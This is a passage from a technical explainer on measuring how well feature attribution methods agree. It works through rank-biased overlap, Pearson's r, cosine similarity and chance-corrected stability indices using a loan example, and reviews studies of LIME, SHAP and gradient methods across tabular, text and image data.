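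RBO is a weighted average of feature agreement over every possible depth. If $F_d$ is the feature agreement at k = d, the formula that Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give is equivalent to

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} F_d$$

The persistence parameter $p$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. It is the probability that an imaginary reader, who starts with the first feature, continues from each feature to the next. This reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ features on average. Corsi and Urbano used values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which correspond to 5, 10 and 20 items. The interviewed data scientists read five to ten features, which would suggest a $p$ between 0.8 and 0.9.

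In the loan example, $p = 0.875$ corresponds to an average of eight features.

| Depth d | Features shared by A and B | Agreement at that depth | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.073 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.049 |

The weighted agreements add up to 0.56. But the eight weights add up to only 0.66, because the formula is defined for infinite lists and the other 0.34 belongs to depths beyond eight. Without a correction, even two identical explanations would score 0.66. The usual remedy is to assume that the agreement at the last known depth continues indefinitely. For two lists of $n$ items, this adds $p^n F_n$, here 0.34 × 1, and brings the score to 0.90. Corsi and Urbano note that researchers typically report this extrapolated version.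 A study that uses the plain sum could report a much lower score for the same explanations, so it should state which version it used.

Unlike rho and tau, RBO gives the top of the list more influence than the tail. Swapping debt and years in the job, which are neighbours near the top, lowers RBO by 0.055, while reversing the four tail features lowers it by 0.044. Reversing the top four features instead, with the tail in the same order as in A, would lower it by 0.27. RBO also handles the extra feature in explanation C more sensibly than rank agreement does, giving A and C a score of 0.73.

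But RBO can be well above zero for opposite rankings when both lists contain the same few features. At depth 8 all eight features match in any order, so the extrapolation adds the full 0.34, and two explanations that rank the features in exactly opposite orders still have an RBO of 0.51. This makes the score of 0.90 for A and B less impressive. Lowering $p$ to 0.5 separates the two cases much better, because it reduces the score of the reversed rankings to 0.04 and that of A and B only to 0.86. But the imaginary reader then looks at only two features on average.

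RBO is better suited to truncated lists. If a user has only the top three features of A and B, and knows nothing about the length or contents of the rest, RBO with $p = 0.875$ must lie between 0.53 and 0.95. The lower limit assumes that all later features differ between the two lists, and the upper limit assumes that they match as far as possible. The width of this range shows how much of the score depends on features the user has not seen. A feature agreement of 1 at k = 3 gives no indication of this. However, RBO ignores signs at every depth, so the conflict over account age does not affect it.

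### Criminal records and credit applications

Krishna and colleagues tested how far real explanations from six methods agree with one another, using four datasets and six kinds of predictive model. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Several of these draw random samples, so two runs of the same method can differ. The team increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, or used far more than the usual number, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement.

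Two of the datasets are tabular: COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of prior offences, and German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. The team trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a small neural network on each dataset. They applied all six methods to the logistic regression and the neural network, but only LIME and KernelSHAP to the two tree-based models, because those models have no gradients.

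The comparison for the neural network on COMPAS used the top five of the seven features and averaged each measure over the test defendants. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Two sets of five features drawn from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.60. But rank agreement can be 0 even when the two sets are identical.

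Krishna and colleagues count a disagreement as non-trivial if rank correlation is below 0.50 or any other measure is below 0.75. A single limit of 0.75 does not suit measures that differ so much in strictness. At k = 5, two top-five rankings that are identical except for one swap of neighbouring features have a rank agreement of 0.60, which would count as a non-trivial disagreement.

Their rank correlations are better evidence that the methods conflict. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, rho over all seven features was negative for multiple defendants. If two explanations have the same features in first and second place, their rho is at least 0.29, even if they rank the other five in opposite orders. A negative rho therefore means that the two methods disagreed about which feature came first or second.

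Some pairs of methods agreed much better than others, whichever measure, model or value of k the team used:

| Strong agreement | Consistently weaker agreement |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient and SmoothGrad | Plain gradient and Integrated Gradients |
| Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient and gradient times input |
| | SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients |
| | SmoothGrad and gradient times input |

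This pattern arises because gradient times input multiplies the model's sensitivity to a feature by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline, whereas the plain gradient and SmoothGrad use the sensitivity alone. For example, if each additional prior offence strongly affects the model's output, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rank a defendant's number of prior offences near the top. But if the defendant has no prior offences, gradient times input gives that feature a score of 0, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0.

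For a logistic regression, the agreement within each of the strong pairs follows from the form of the model. The model applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the features, so the derivative of the output with respect to feature $i$ is $c\,w_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $c$ depends on the input but is the same for every feature. SmoothGrad averages this derivative over noisy copies of the input, which changes only $c$. The gradient and SmoothGrad therefore both rank the features by the size of $w_i$ and give them the same signs. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 both rank them by the size of $w_i x_i$. Apart from ties and numerical error, all four top-k measures must equal 1 within each pair on any dataset.

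Krishna and colleagues found that the methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression. They suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity, since a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one. That is plausible, but some pairs of gradient-based methods cannot disagree on the logistic regression, so for those pairs any disagreement on the network counts as an increase. The network was also slightly less accurate than the logistic regression (73% compared with 75% on COMPAS, and 64% compared with 65% on German Credit), so some of the additional disagreement may concern irregularities in the network that did not help it predict.

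### News sentences

For text, the team used AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, to classify each sentence by topic, and it classified about 91% of the test sentences correctly. Each word counted as a feature, and k was 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence. They explained the predictions for 7,600 test sentences.

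Agreement was lower than on the tabular data. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. At k = 11, a rank agreement of 0.1 means that about one position in eleven holds the same word in both explanations. Krishna and colleagues overstate the conflict when they interpret this as disagreement over more than 90% of the top features. A word in fourth place in one explanation and fifth in the other counts against rank agreement, and one additional word at the top can put all the others out of position. In a list of eleven, where many words are likely to have similar scores, exact matches will be rare even between methods that broadly agree.

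Feature agreement better reflects what a reader would notice. The plain gradient and gradient times input scored 0.61, so on average they shared between six and seven of their top eleven words. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also agreed more than most pairs did, while the perturbation-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, agreed less with the gradient-based ones.

Surprisingly, the plain gradient and gradient times input agreed comparatively well on text, though they were among the pairs that consistently disagreed on the tables. One possible reason is that tables can contain zeros, and a value of zero gives a feature a gradient-times-input score of zero however sensitive the model is to it. A word enters the model as a list of numbers, which are almost never all zero. Whatever the reason, the same two methods can agree well on one kind of data and badly on another, so strong agreement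 on tables does not establish that two methods are interchangeable.

Over all the words, LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP had only 0.113. Both used 500 perturbed copies per sentence, so the different weights they give those copies may explain the gap. Both correlations also depend on how the methods order many unimportant words.

### Regions and pixels in photographs

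LIME and KernelSHAP agreed more on photographs than on tables or news sentences. The team explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 1,449 pictures. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the features were superpixels, or connected regions of an image. Besides the rank correlation of about 0.90 reported earlier, the two methods reached the following averages.

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP on superpixels |
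|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |

Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement shows that about 97% of the shared top regions had the same sign in both explanations. About 89% had the same position. Rank agreement was high here, even though it was close to zero for most pairs on news sentences.

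The size and number of the features probably explain much of this. The team took the regions from segmentation maps that came with the pictures and outline whole objects, such as a person or a bicycle. Most pictures therefore have few regions, so two methods have few chances to disagree about their order. A whole object also tends to matter either clearly or hardly at all, so small differences in the scores are less likely to change the ranking.

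On single pixels, by contrast, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produced almost unrelated rankings, and the other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly. The use of pixels may not be the only cause, because this pair was already among those with weaker agreement on the tabular data. Adding up the gradient-based methods' pixel scores within each region would make the comparison fairer and probably raise agreement, but it would lose detail. If one method highlights a dog's ears and another its paws, they would agree perfectly when the whole dog is one region, despite highlighting different pixels.

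## The case for comparing the scores themselves

Rank correlations and top-k measures use the scores only to order the features. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that this magnifies differences too small to matter. Two features get different ranks whether their scores differ by 0.001 or by 0.5, so a little noise can change a ranking a lot. Jain and Wallace had already seen this problem among the lowest-ranked features, and Jukić and colleagues add that it affects the most important words when their scores are close together.

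Their example uses invented scores from two methods that explain why a model classified the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" as positive.

| Word | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| old | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| great | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both methods make "great" by far the most important word and give the other six scores of almost zero. But they rank those six in opposite orders, so 15 of the 21 pairs of words are discordant and tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. That is lower than two random rankings would score on average. Pearson's r, the linear correlation of the raw scores, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues recommend r because it measures whether two methods give similar scores to the same words, and small amounts of noise hardly affect it.

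### Pearson's r for the loan application

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of feature $i$ in the two explanations, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean scores, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

For the loan application, the mean score is 0.03 in A and 0.069 in B.

| Feature | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Product |
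|---|---|---|---|
| f1 income | +0.370 | +0.311 | +0.1152 |
| f2 existing debt | −0.330 | −0.249 | +0.0821 |
| f3 years in current job | +0.170 | +0.211 | +0.0359 |
| f4 age of oldest account | −0.130 | +0.021 | −0.0028 |
| f5 savings | +0.010 | −0.059 | −0.0006 |
| f6 length of the loan | −0.060 | −0.089 | +0.0053 |
| f7 years at current address | −0.010 | −0.039 | +0.0004 |
| f8 number of dependants | −0.020 | −0.109 | +0.0022 |

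The products add up to 0.2377. The squared deviations add up to 0.2958 for A and 0.2285 for B, so r is 0.2377/√(0.2958 × 0.2285) = 0.91. On absolute values, r is 0.92.

Income, debt and years in the job contribute 98% of the sum of the products, so the tail has almost no influence on r. Putting B's tail in the same order as A's would raise r on absolute values only from 0.92 to 0.93, but it would raise tau from 0.50 to 0.93. Jukić and colleagues want a measure that gives the tail little influence, as r does.

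However, r also falls only slightly when the signs differ, as they do for account age, which counts against the applicant in A and for the applicant in B. If B's score for that feature were −0.09 instead of +0.09, r would rise only from 0.91 to 0.96. A user who cares about signs would see a clear conflict, but an r of 0.91 gives little hint of it.

### The influence of one large score

The Rashomon example looks less convincing without the word "great". For each of the other six words, the two methods' scores add up to 0.07, so one score falls exactly as much as the other rises, and r is −1. With "great" included, r is 0.99, and it would stay between 0.99 and 1.00 whichever of the 720 possible orders the second method gave the other six.

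In this example, r shows little more than that both methods gave "great" a much larger score than anything else. If the second method had swapped the scores of "great" and "Rashomon", r would be −0.17. Feature agreement at k = 1 distinguishes these two cases just as well and is easier to explain.

But r, unlike tau and feature agreement, reflects how far the top word stands out. Suppose both methods gave "great" the same score, and the other words kept theirs.

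| Score of "great" in both methods | Pearson's r | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| 0.12 | 0.56 | −0.43 |
| 0.23 | 0.90 | −0.43 |

The reversed order of the other words is a real disagreement when "great" scores 0.08, because it is barely ahead of words that score up to 0.06. Their order matters much less when "great" scores 0.23 and is well ahead. Tau is the same in all three cases.

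*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar effect in the outputs of two models. Suppose two independent classifiers are nearly always right and the two classes are equally common. Their outputs form two tight clusters, one for each class, which pull r towards 1 even though the classifiers have nothing else in common. The expected tau is only 0.5, because about half of all pairs of inputs come from the same class and the order within those pairs is random. The paper therefore uses tau to judge how well a simpler surrogate model imitates a neural network.

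This objection applies only partly to attributions. Two accurate classifiers agree because both are usually right, so their agreement doesn't show whether one imitates the other. When two explanations both single out "great", their agreement is useful to a reader, but r can be close to 1 even if they agree on nothing else. Zeros that both methods assign can also raise r, especially when the attributions are sparse.

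### Distance and angle

Two other measures also use the raw scores. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists, treated as points in space:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

The Euclidean distance between A and B is 0.25. Account age alone contributes 59% of the squared distance, so the opposite signs affect this measure much more than they affect r. But the distance has no fixed maximum and depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score in B increases the distance to 0.59 but doesn't change r. The distance can also stay small when features change rank between reruns of the same method.

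Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products by the lengths of the two lists as vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores but, unlike Pearson's r, changes when the same constant is added to every score. For A and B it is 0.89, or 0.96 on absolute values. Pearson's r is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean. The subtraction removes the high cosine that unrelated lists of positive numbers have, but it lets tiny differences decide the result when all the scores are nearly equal. For example, the scores 0.101, 0.100 and 0.099 and their reverse have a cosine of 0.9999 and an r of −1. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, call r unstable for this reason, and Jukić and colleagues find the same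 fault in rank correlation.

Wang and Kong wanted to protect models against attacks that imperceptibly change an image to alter its attribution but not the model's prediction. Researchers usually measure the damage with tau, but they cannot train a model to maximise tau directly. Training needs a measure that changes smoothly, and tau jumps when two features swap places and is constant otherwise. A distance between the attributions is one possible substitute. However, Wang and Kong show altered attributions with very different taus that are all equally far from the original when distance is the sum of absolute differences. Cosine similarity followed tau much better.

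They also prove that, under certain conditions, if one attribution has a higher cosine similarity to the original than another does, its expected tau with the original is at least as high. The theorem assumes non-negative scores and concerns averages, so it justifies using cosine similarity as a training target more than as a measure for signed explanations like A and B.

### Scores that mean different things

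Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that scores from different explanation methods, such as LIME coefficients and Shapley values, are not directly comparable. One of them still wanted the explanations to provide "consistent insights", meaning the same top features in the same order.

This is a strong objection to Euclidean distance, which is zero only if the scores are equal. Pearson's r partly avoids it, because two methods whose scores differ only by a constant positive factor have an r of 1. But the scores of two methods rarely differ so simply. In a linear model, for instance, the SHAP value is the plain gradient times the feature's value minus its average, and this difference varies from feature to feature and can be negative.

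The r between plain gradients and gradient times input can also depend on an arbitrary choice of units for the features. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its plain gradient by 1,000, although the model's predictions stay the same. Gradient times input does not change, because the value of the feature shrinks by the same factor. Rank measures have this problem too, so comparing the order, as the interviewees prefer, does not avoid it.

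Comparing ranks is safer when one method exaggerates large scores. Suppose a method returned the cube of every score in A. All eight features would keep their order and signs, so rho and tau would be 1, but r on absolute values would be 0.92. A and B have the same r, even though they order the features differently. An r of 0.92 is therefore not enough to tell whether two explanations differ in the order of the features or only in how steeply importance falls off.

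*Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on evaluating measures of machine-translation quality, makes the same distinction. Pearson's r favours a noisy but broadly linear measure and penalises a nonlinear one that gets the order perfectly right. Where both linearity and order matter, the paper recommends reporting r and tau together. *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of attribution methods for time series, reported Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and the Jaccard similarity of the most important points. It included the Jaccard similarity because agreement on irrelevant points is weak evidence that an attribution is correct.

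### Higher values on a different scale

Jukić and colleagues compared tau and r on real explanations from two kinds of model that Neely and colleagues had also used, a BiLSTM with attention and DistilBERT. They trained each model from five random seeds on each of four datasets: SST and IMDB (film reviews), SUBJ (subjective and objective snippets about films) and TREC (questions about things or people). The explanation methods were DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. They left out LIME because it would have taken too long on the full test sets. They also removed texts with fewer than three words, because with two words both tau and r can only be 1 or −1.

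Pearson's r was higher than tau for every pair of methods except DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on the BiLSTM, which agreed perfectly by both measures. Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that tau penalised harmless changes of rank, and call r the better estimate of agreement. But r and tau have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a given tau corresponds to an r of $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, which is higher than tau for any positive tau below 1. The table applies this conversion to their results for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. The conversion is only approximate here because the figures are averages over many texts.

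| Model | Dataset | Measured tau | r implied by tau | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| BiLSTM | SST | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM | TREC | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| BiLSTM | IMDB | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT | SUBJ | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT | SST | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT | TREC | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

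On SUBJ and SST, the difference in scale accounts for most or nearly all of the gap. For the related methods Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients, r on the BiLSTM was even slightly lower than tau implies on three of the four datasets. On SUBJ, for instance, r was 0.78, compared with an implied 0.83.

The IMDB result for the BiLSTM is better evidence for their argument, because an r of 0.60 is well above the implied 0.43. Full reviews contain many unimportant words, whose order affects tau much more than r. But a few very large scores could produce the same gap, as in the Rashomon example. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct score of each word, so the experiment cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

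### When tau and r move in opposite directions

Jukić and colleagues also tried to increase agreement by changing how they trained the models. After a network has read a sentence, its internal vector for each word contains information about the other words too, and these vectors can become very similar. The team suspected that explanation methods then struggle to trace a prediction back to particular words. They tested two penalties originally meant to make attention weights more faithful. Tutek and Šnajder had proposed the tying penalty themselves in earlier work, while the conicity penalty came from another team:

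- The conicity penalty lowers the average cosine similarity between each word's vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text.
- The tying penalty keeps each word's vector close to the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word when it enters the model.

For each penalty, they chose the strongest setting that kept the model's F1 score on validation data, a measure of classification accuracy, within three points of the original. The table gives the average agreement over all pairs of methods.

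| Model and dataset | Tau: none | Tau: conicity | Tau: tying | r: none | r: conicity | r: tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM, TREC | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
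| DistilBERT, SST | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised both r and tau in every row, so that result does not depend on which measure is used. Jukić and colleagues write that both penalties had a positive effect on both measures, but conicity did not always do so. With the BiLSTM, it lowered tau and raised r on SUBJ, and did the opposite on IMDB. In both cases, a study that used only one measure would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. One possible reason is that the penalty changes how importance is spread over the words. If it concentrates importance on fewer words, r can rise even while the order of the remaining words gets less consistent.

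The spread of importance could also affect another of their findings. They used r to compare "easy" texts, which the model classified correctly after all five rounds of training, with "ambiguous" ones, which it classified correctly after two or three. Without a penalty, agreement was lower on the easy texts than on the ambiguous ones (0.28 compared with 0.48 on SUBJ, and 0.24 compared with 0.36 on SST). Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the right class that small changes to the input hardly affect the prediction, which leaves gradient-based methods little change to measure. But if the evidence is spread over many words, there is also no single large score like that of "great" to keep r high. Some of the difference might therefore come from using r, and calculating tau for the same groups of texts would help to separate the two explanations.

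### Similar results in an earlier study

Jukić and colleagues found consistently higher values of r than of tau. Neely and colleagues mention in a footnote that r and tau gave similar results, but they may have meant similar conclusions rather than similar numbers. Their mean tau of 0.11 between methods on DistilBERT corresponds to an r of about 0.17, which is still weak. In the later study, Jukić and colleagues found an r between 0.17 and 0.27 on DistilBERT when they compared DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients or Grad-SHAP. Agreement between these methods on DistilBERT is therefore poor by either measure.

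For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on the BiLSTM, Neely and colleagues measured a tau of 0.87 on SST-2 and 0.73 on IMDb, while Jukić and colleagues measured 0.35 and 0.28 on the corresponding datasets. These differences between the studies are larger than any difference between tau and r in the later study.

Several differences in the experiments could be responsible. Neely and colleagues trained for up to 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, and explained only a sample of the test inputs. Jukić and colleagues trained for five epochs, used different word embeddings and explained the whole test set. The baselines may also have differed. Deep-SHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several baselines, so the two methods give identical scores when there is only one. Deep-SHAP and DeepLIFT agreed perfectly on Jukić and colleagues' BiLSTM, but their tau was 0.87 on Neely and colleagues'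 BiLSTM for SST-2.

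## The case for reading a score against a reference level

Over all eight features of the loan application, A and B have a feature agreement of 1 and a signed rank agreement of 0.125, because only income has the same position and the same sign in both. These are the highest and lowest scores that any top-k measure gives this pair at any k. But any two explanations of eight features share all eight, so a feature agreement of 1 is no better than chance. Unrelated explanations would have an average signed rank agreement of 0.0625, so 0.125 is twice the chance level. This is still weak evidence of agreement, since about 39% of unrelated pairs would have at least one feature that matches in position and sign.

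An agreement score is hard to interpret without a reference level. The most common one is the chance level, the average score of two unrelated rankings. A score near it is not evidence that the rankings are related. Another reference level is the agreement between two runs of the same method on the same prediction, which shows how much disagreement comes from noise alone.

### What two unrelated rankings would score

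Suppose A's ranking of $d$ features is fixed and B's is completely random. Each feature in A's top-k set then has probability $k/d$ of also being in B's. The two sets share $k \times k/d = k^2/d$ features on average, so the chance level of feature agreement is $k/d$.

For rank agreement, the feature ranked first in A has a probability of $1/d$ of being ranked first in B, and the same holds for every other position. The $k$ positions therefore give $k/d$ matches on average, and dividing by $k$ gives a chance level of $1/d$, whatever the value of $k$. If signs are also random, with plus and minus equally likely, half of the matched features have the same sign on average, so the chance levels are $k/(2d)$ for sign agreement and $1/(2d)$ for signed rank agreement.

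Feature agreement also has a floor when k is more than half of d. Two top-k sets fill $2k$ places, but there are only $d$ different features to fill them, so at least $2k - d$ features must be in both sets:

$$\text{feature agreement} \ge \frac{2k-d}{k}$$

The table applies these formulas to the loan application and to two of the designs that Krishna and colleagues used.

| | Formula | Loan application, 3 of 8 features | COMPAS, 5 of 7 features | News sentences, 11 of about 44 words |
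|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement by chance | k/d | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement by chance | 1/d | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement by chance | k/2d | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement by chance | 1/2d | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Lowest possible feature agreement | (2k − d)/k | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

On COMPAS, two random rankings score 0.71 on average, so Krishna and colleagues' threshold of 0.75 for non-trivial disagreement is of little use there. Two random sets of five features chosen from seven share four or five features in 11 out of 21 cases, so unrelated explanations would count as agreeing 52% of the time.

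On the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. A value of 0.09 is still about four times the chance level for these sentences, although it would be below chance on COMPAS. The plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61 on the news sentences, far above the chance level of 0.25, but the same value would also be below chance on COMPAS.

The figures for news are slightly too low. The number of top words was always 11, but the sentences varied in length, and a 20-word sentence has a chance level of 0.55. If half the sentences had 30 words and half had 58, the average length would still be 44, but the average chance level would be 0.28. A careful study would calculate the chance level for each text and average the results.

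The assumption about signs can also be wrong. If 70% of the scores are positive in both explanations, two random signs match 58% of the time instead of 50%, and the chance levels of both sign measures rise in proportion.

### Correcting a score for chance

Researchers in feature selection had this problem before anyone compared attributions. A feature selection algorithm picks the input features that a model will use, and it can pick different ones when the training data change slightly. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, wanted to measure how far repeated runs of such an algorithm agree. She required an index that rises with the number of shared features, has fixed limits and gives the same value for random sets of any size. She proposed

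$$\frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}{\text{maximum overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}$$

The expected overlap is $k^2/d$ and the maximum is $k$. Dividing everything by $k$ gives a correction for feature agreement $F$:

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{F - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

After correction for chance, identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0 on average. In Kuncheva's example, two runs on a ten-feature dataset share two of their top three features. Feature agreement is 0.67 and the chance level is 0.30, so the corrected value is 0.52.

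The correction makes a large difference to the loan application when k is high.

| k | Feature agreement of A and B | Lowest possible | Chance level | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 | −0.14 |
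| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

At k = 7, a feature agreement of 0.86 is the lowest score two explanations can get, even though it looks high. A leaves out only the number of dependants and B leaves out only savings, so their sets differ as much as two sets of seven can. At k = 8 the correction divides zero by zero, which is reasonable because both sets contain every feature and are always identical.

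Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 measures of stability and found that several of them, including Jaccard similarity, gave random selections higher scores as the sets grew. With so many measures available, they warn, researchers may be drawn to whichever one makes their own algorithm look most stable. Their alternative works for any number of sets at once:

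$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1 - \frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}$$

Here $\bar k$ is the average size of the sets, and $s_f^2$ is the sample variance of a variable that is 1 when a set contains feature $f$ and 0 otherwise. The numerator is zero if all the sets are identical. When all the sets have the same size, $\Phi$ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. For the top three features of A, B and the variant C, in which the number of dependants moves to first place, $\Phi$ is 0.64. A study of six explanation methods could report one value of $\Phi$ for each prediction instead of 15 pairwise values.

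Nogueira and colleagues also prove that $\Phi$ equals Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among raters, such as doctors sorting patients into two categories. They adopt a scale for kappa from the medical literature, on which a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. On that scale, sharing four of the top five COMPAS features is poor agreement, because a feature agreement of 0.80 corrects to only 0.30. The boundaries are conventions, but random rankings rarely reach them on average, whatever the number of features, which is an advantage over Krishna and colleagues' limit of 0.75 for raw scores.

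Kappa can mislead if it uses the wrong chance level. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) uses kappa to compare the top k SHAP features of similarly accurate models of driving scenes, with k running from 1 to half of the features. It cites a variant that treats "important" and "unimportant" as equally likely labels, which sets the expected agreement at 50%. But with 40 features and k = 2, two random sets agree on about 90% of the features because both leave most of them out. The variant would therefore give unrelated explanations a kappa of 0.81, while the standard version, which calculates expected agreement from the actual share of important features, gives 0.

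Correcting a score for average chance agreement does not remove the uncertainty about a single pair. Two random top-three sets from eight features share at least two features 29% of the time, so the overlap between A and C, with a corrected value of 0.47, could easily be luck. Averages over a whole test set vary much less. Krishna and colleagues report standard errors of at most 0.009 on COMPAS, so even a small gap between an average and the chance level there is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

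A score slightly above chance may not mean much. For example, two methods that explain predictions about defendants can agree more than random rankings would because both rank the number of prior offences near the top for nearly every defendant, even if they agree on nothing particular to the case. A stricter reference level is the score from comparing one method's explanation for one defendant with the other method's explanation for a different defendant. Only agreement above that level is specific to the individual prediction.

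### A random baseline for highlighted words

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared explanation methods with a random baseline, which few others have done. They trained DistilBERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used six methods to explain its predictions for 9,842 sentence pairs. To score the agreement between two methods, they gave each word 1 if both methods selected it and 0.5 if only one did, then averaged over the selected words. When both methods select the same number of words, the score equals $1/(2 - F)$, where $F$ is the fraction of each method's words that the other also selects, so it runs from 0.5 to 1.

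The average score was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for random selections. These scores correspond to feature agreement of about 0.36 and 0.15. Kamp and colleagues also counted phrases instead of words, so that two methods agreed even if they highlighted different words of the same phrase. This raised the average to 0.69 but the random baseline to only 0.57. They conclude that methods agree better on phrases than on words.

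The baseline was probably too low for both comparisons. It was calculated for selections of four words per text, but the procedure behind the scores of 0.61 and 0.69 selected an average of 4.5 to 7.3 words, depending on the method. Larger selections overlap more by chance. In another test, the team shuffled each method's scores among the words of a text and compared them with the original scores. This gave baselines of 0.56 to 0.60 for words and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases. The phrase baselines average 0.66, so the advantage over chance for phrases shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.03, no larger than for words.

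Kamp and colleagues used the shuffled scores to judge individual methods. Integrated Gradients had a baseline of 0.60, but its agreement with the other methods was only 0.58 to 0.59. Gradient times input also failed to beat its baseline when compared with some methods. Kamp and colleagues call both methods unreliable, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the methods select different numbers of words. Integrated Gradients selected about seven words and Partition SHAP about four and a half, and two selections of those sizes overlap less by chance than two selections of seven. The chance level for this pair is roughly 0.57, slightly below the agreement the two methods reached. When the team based the selection on positive scores only, every method beat its baseline. The result therefore depends on the size of the selections as well as on the methods.

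### Does disagreement grow with the number of features?

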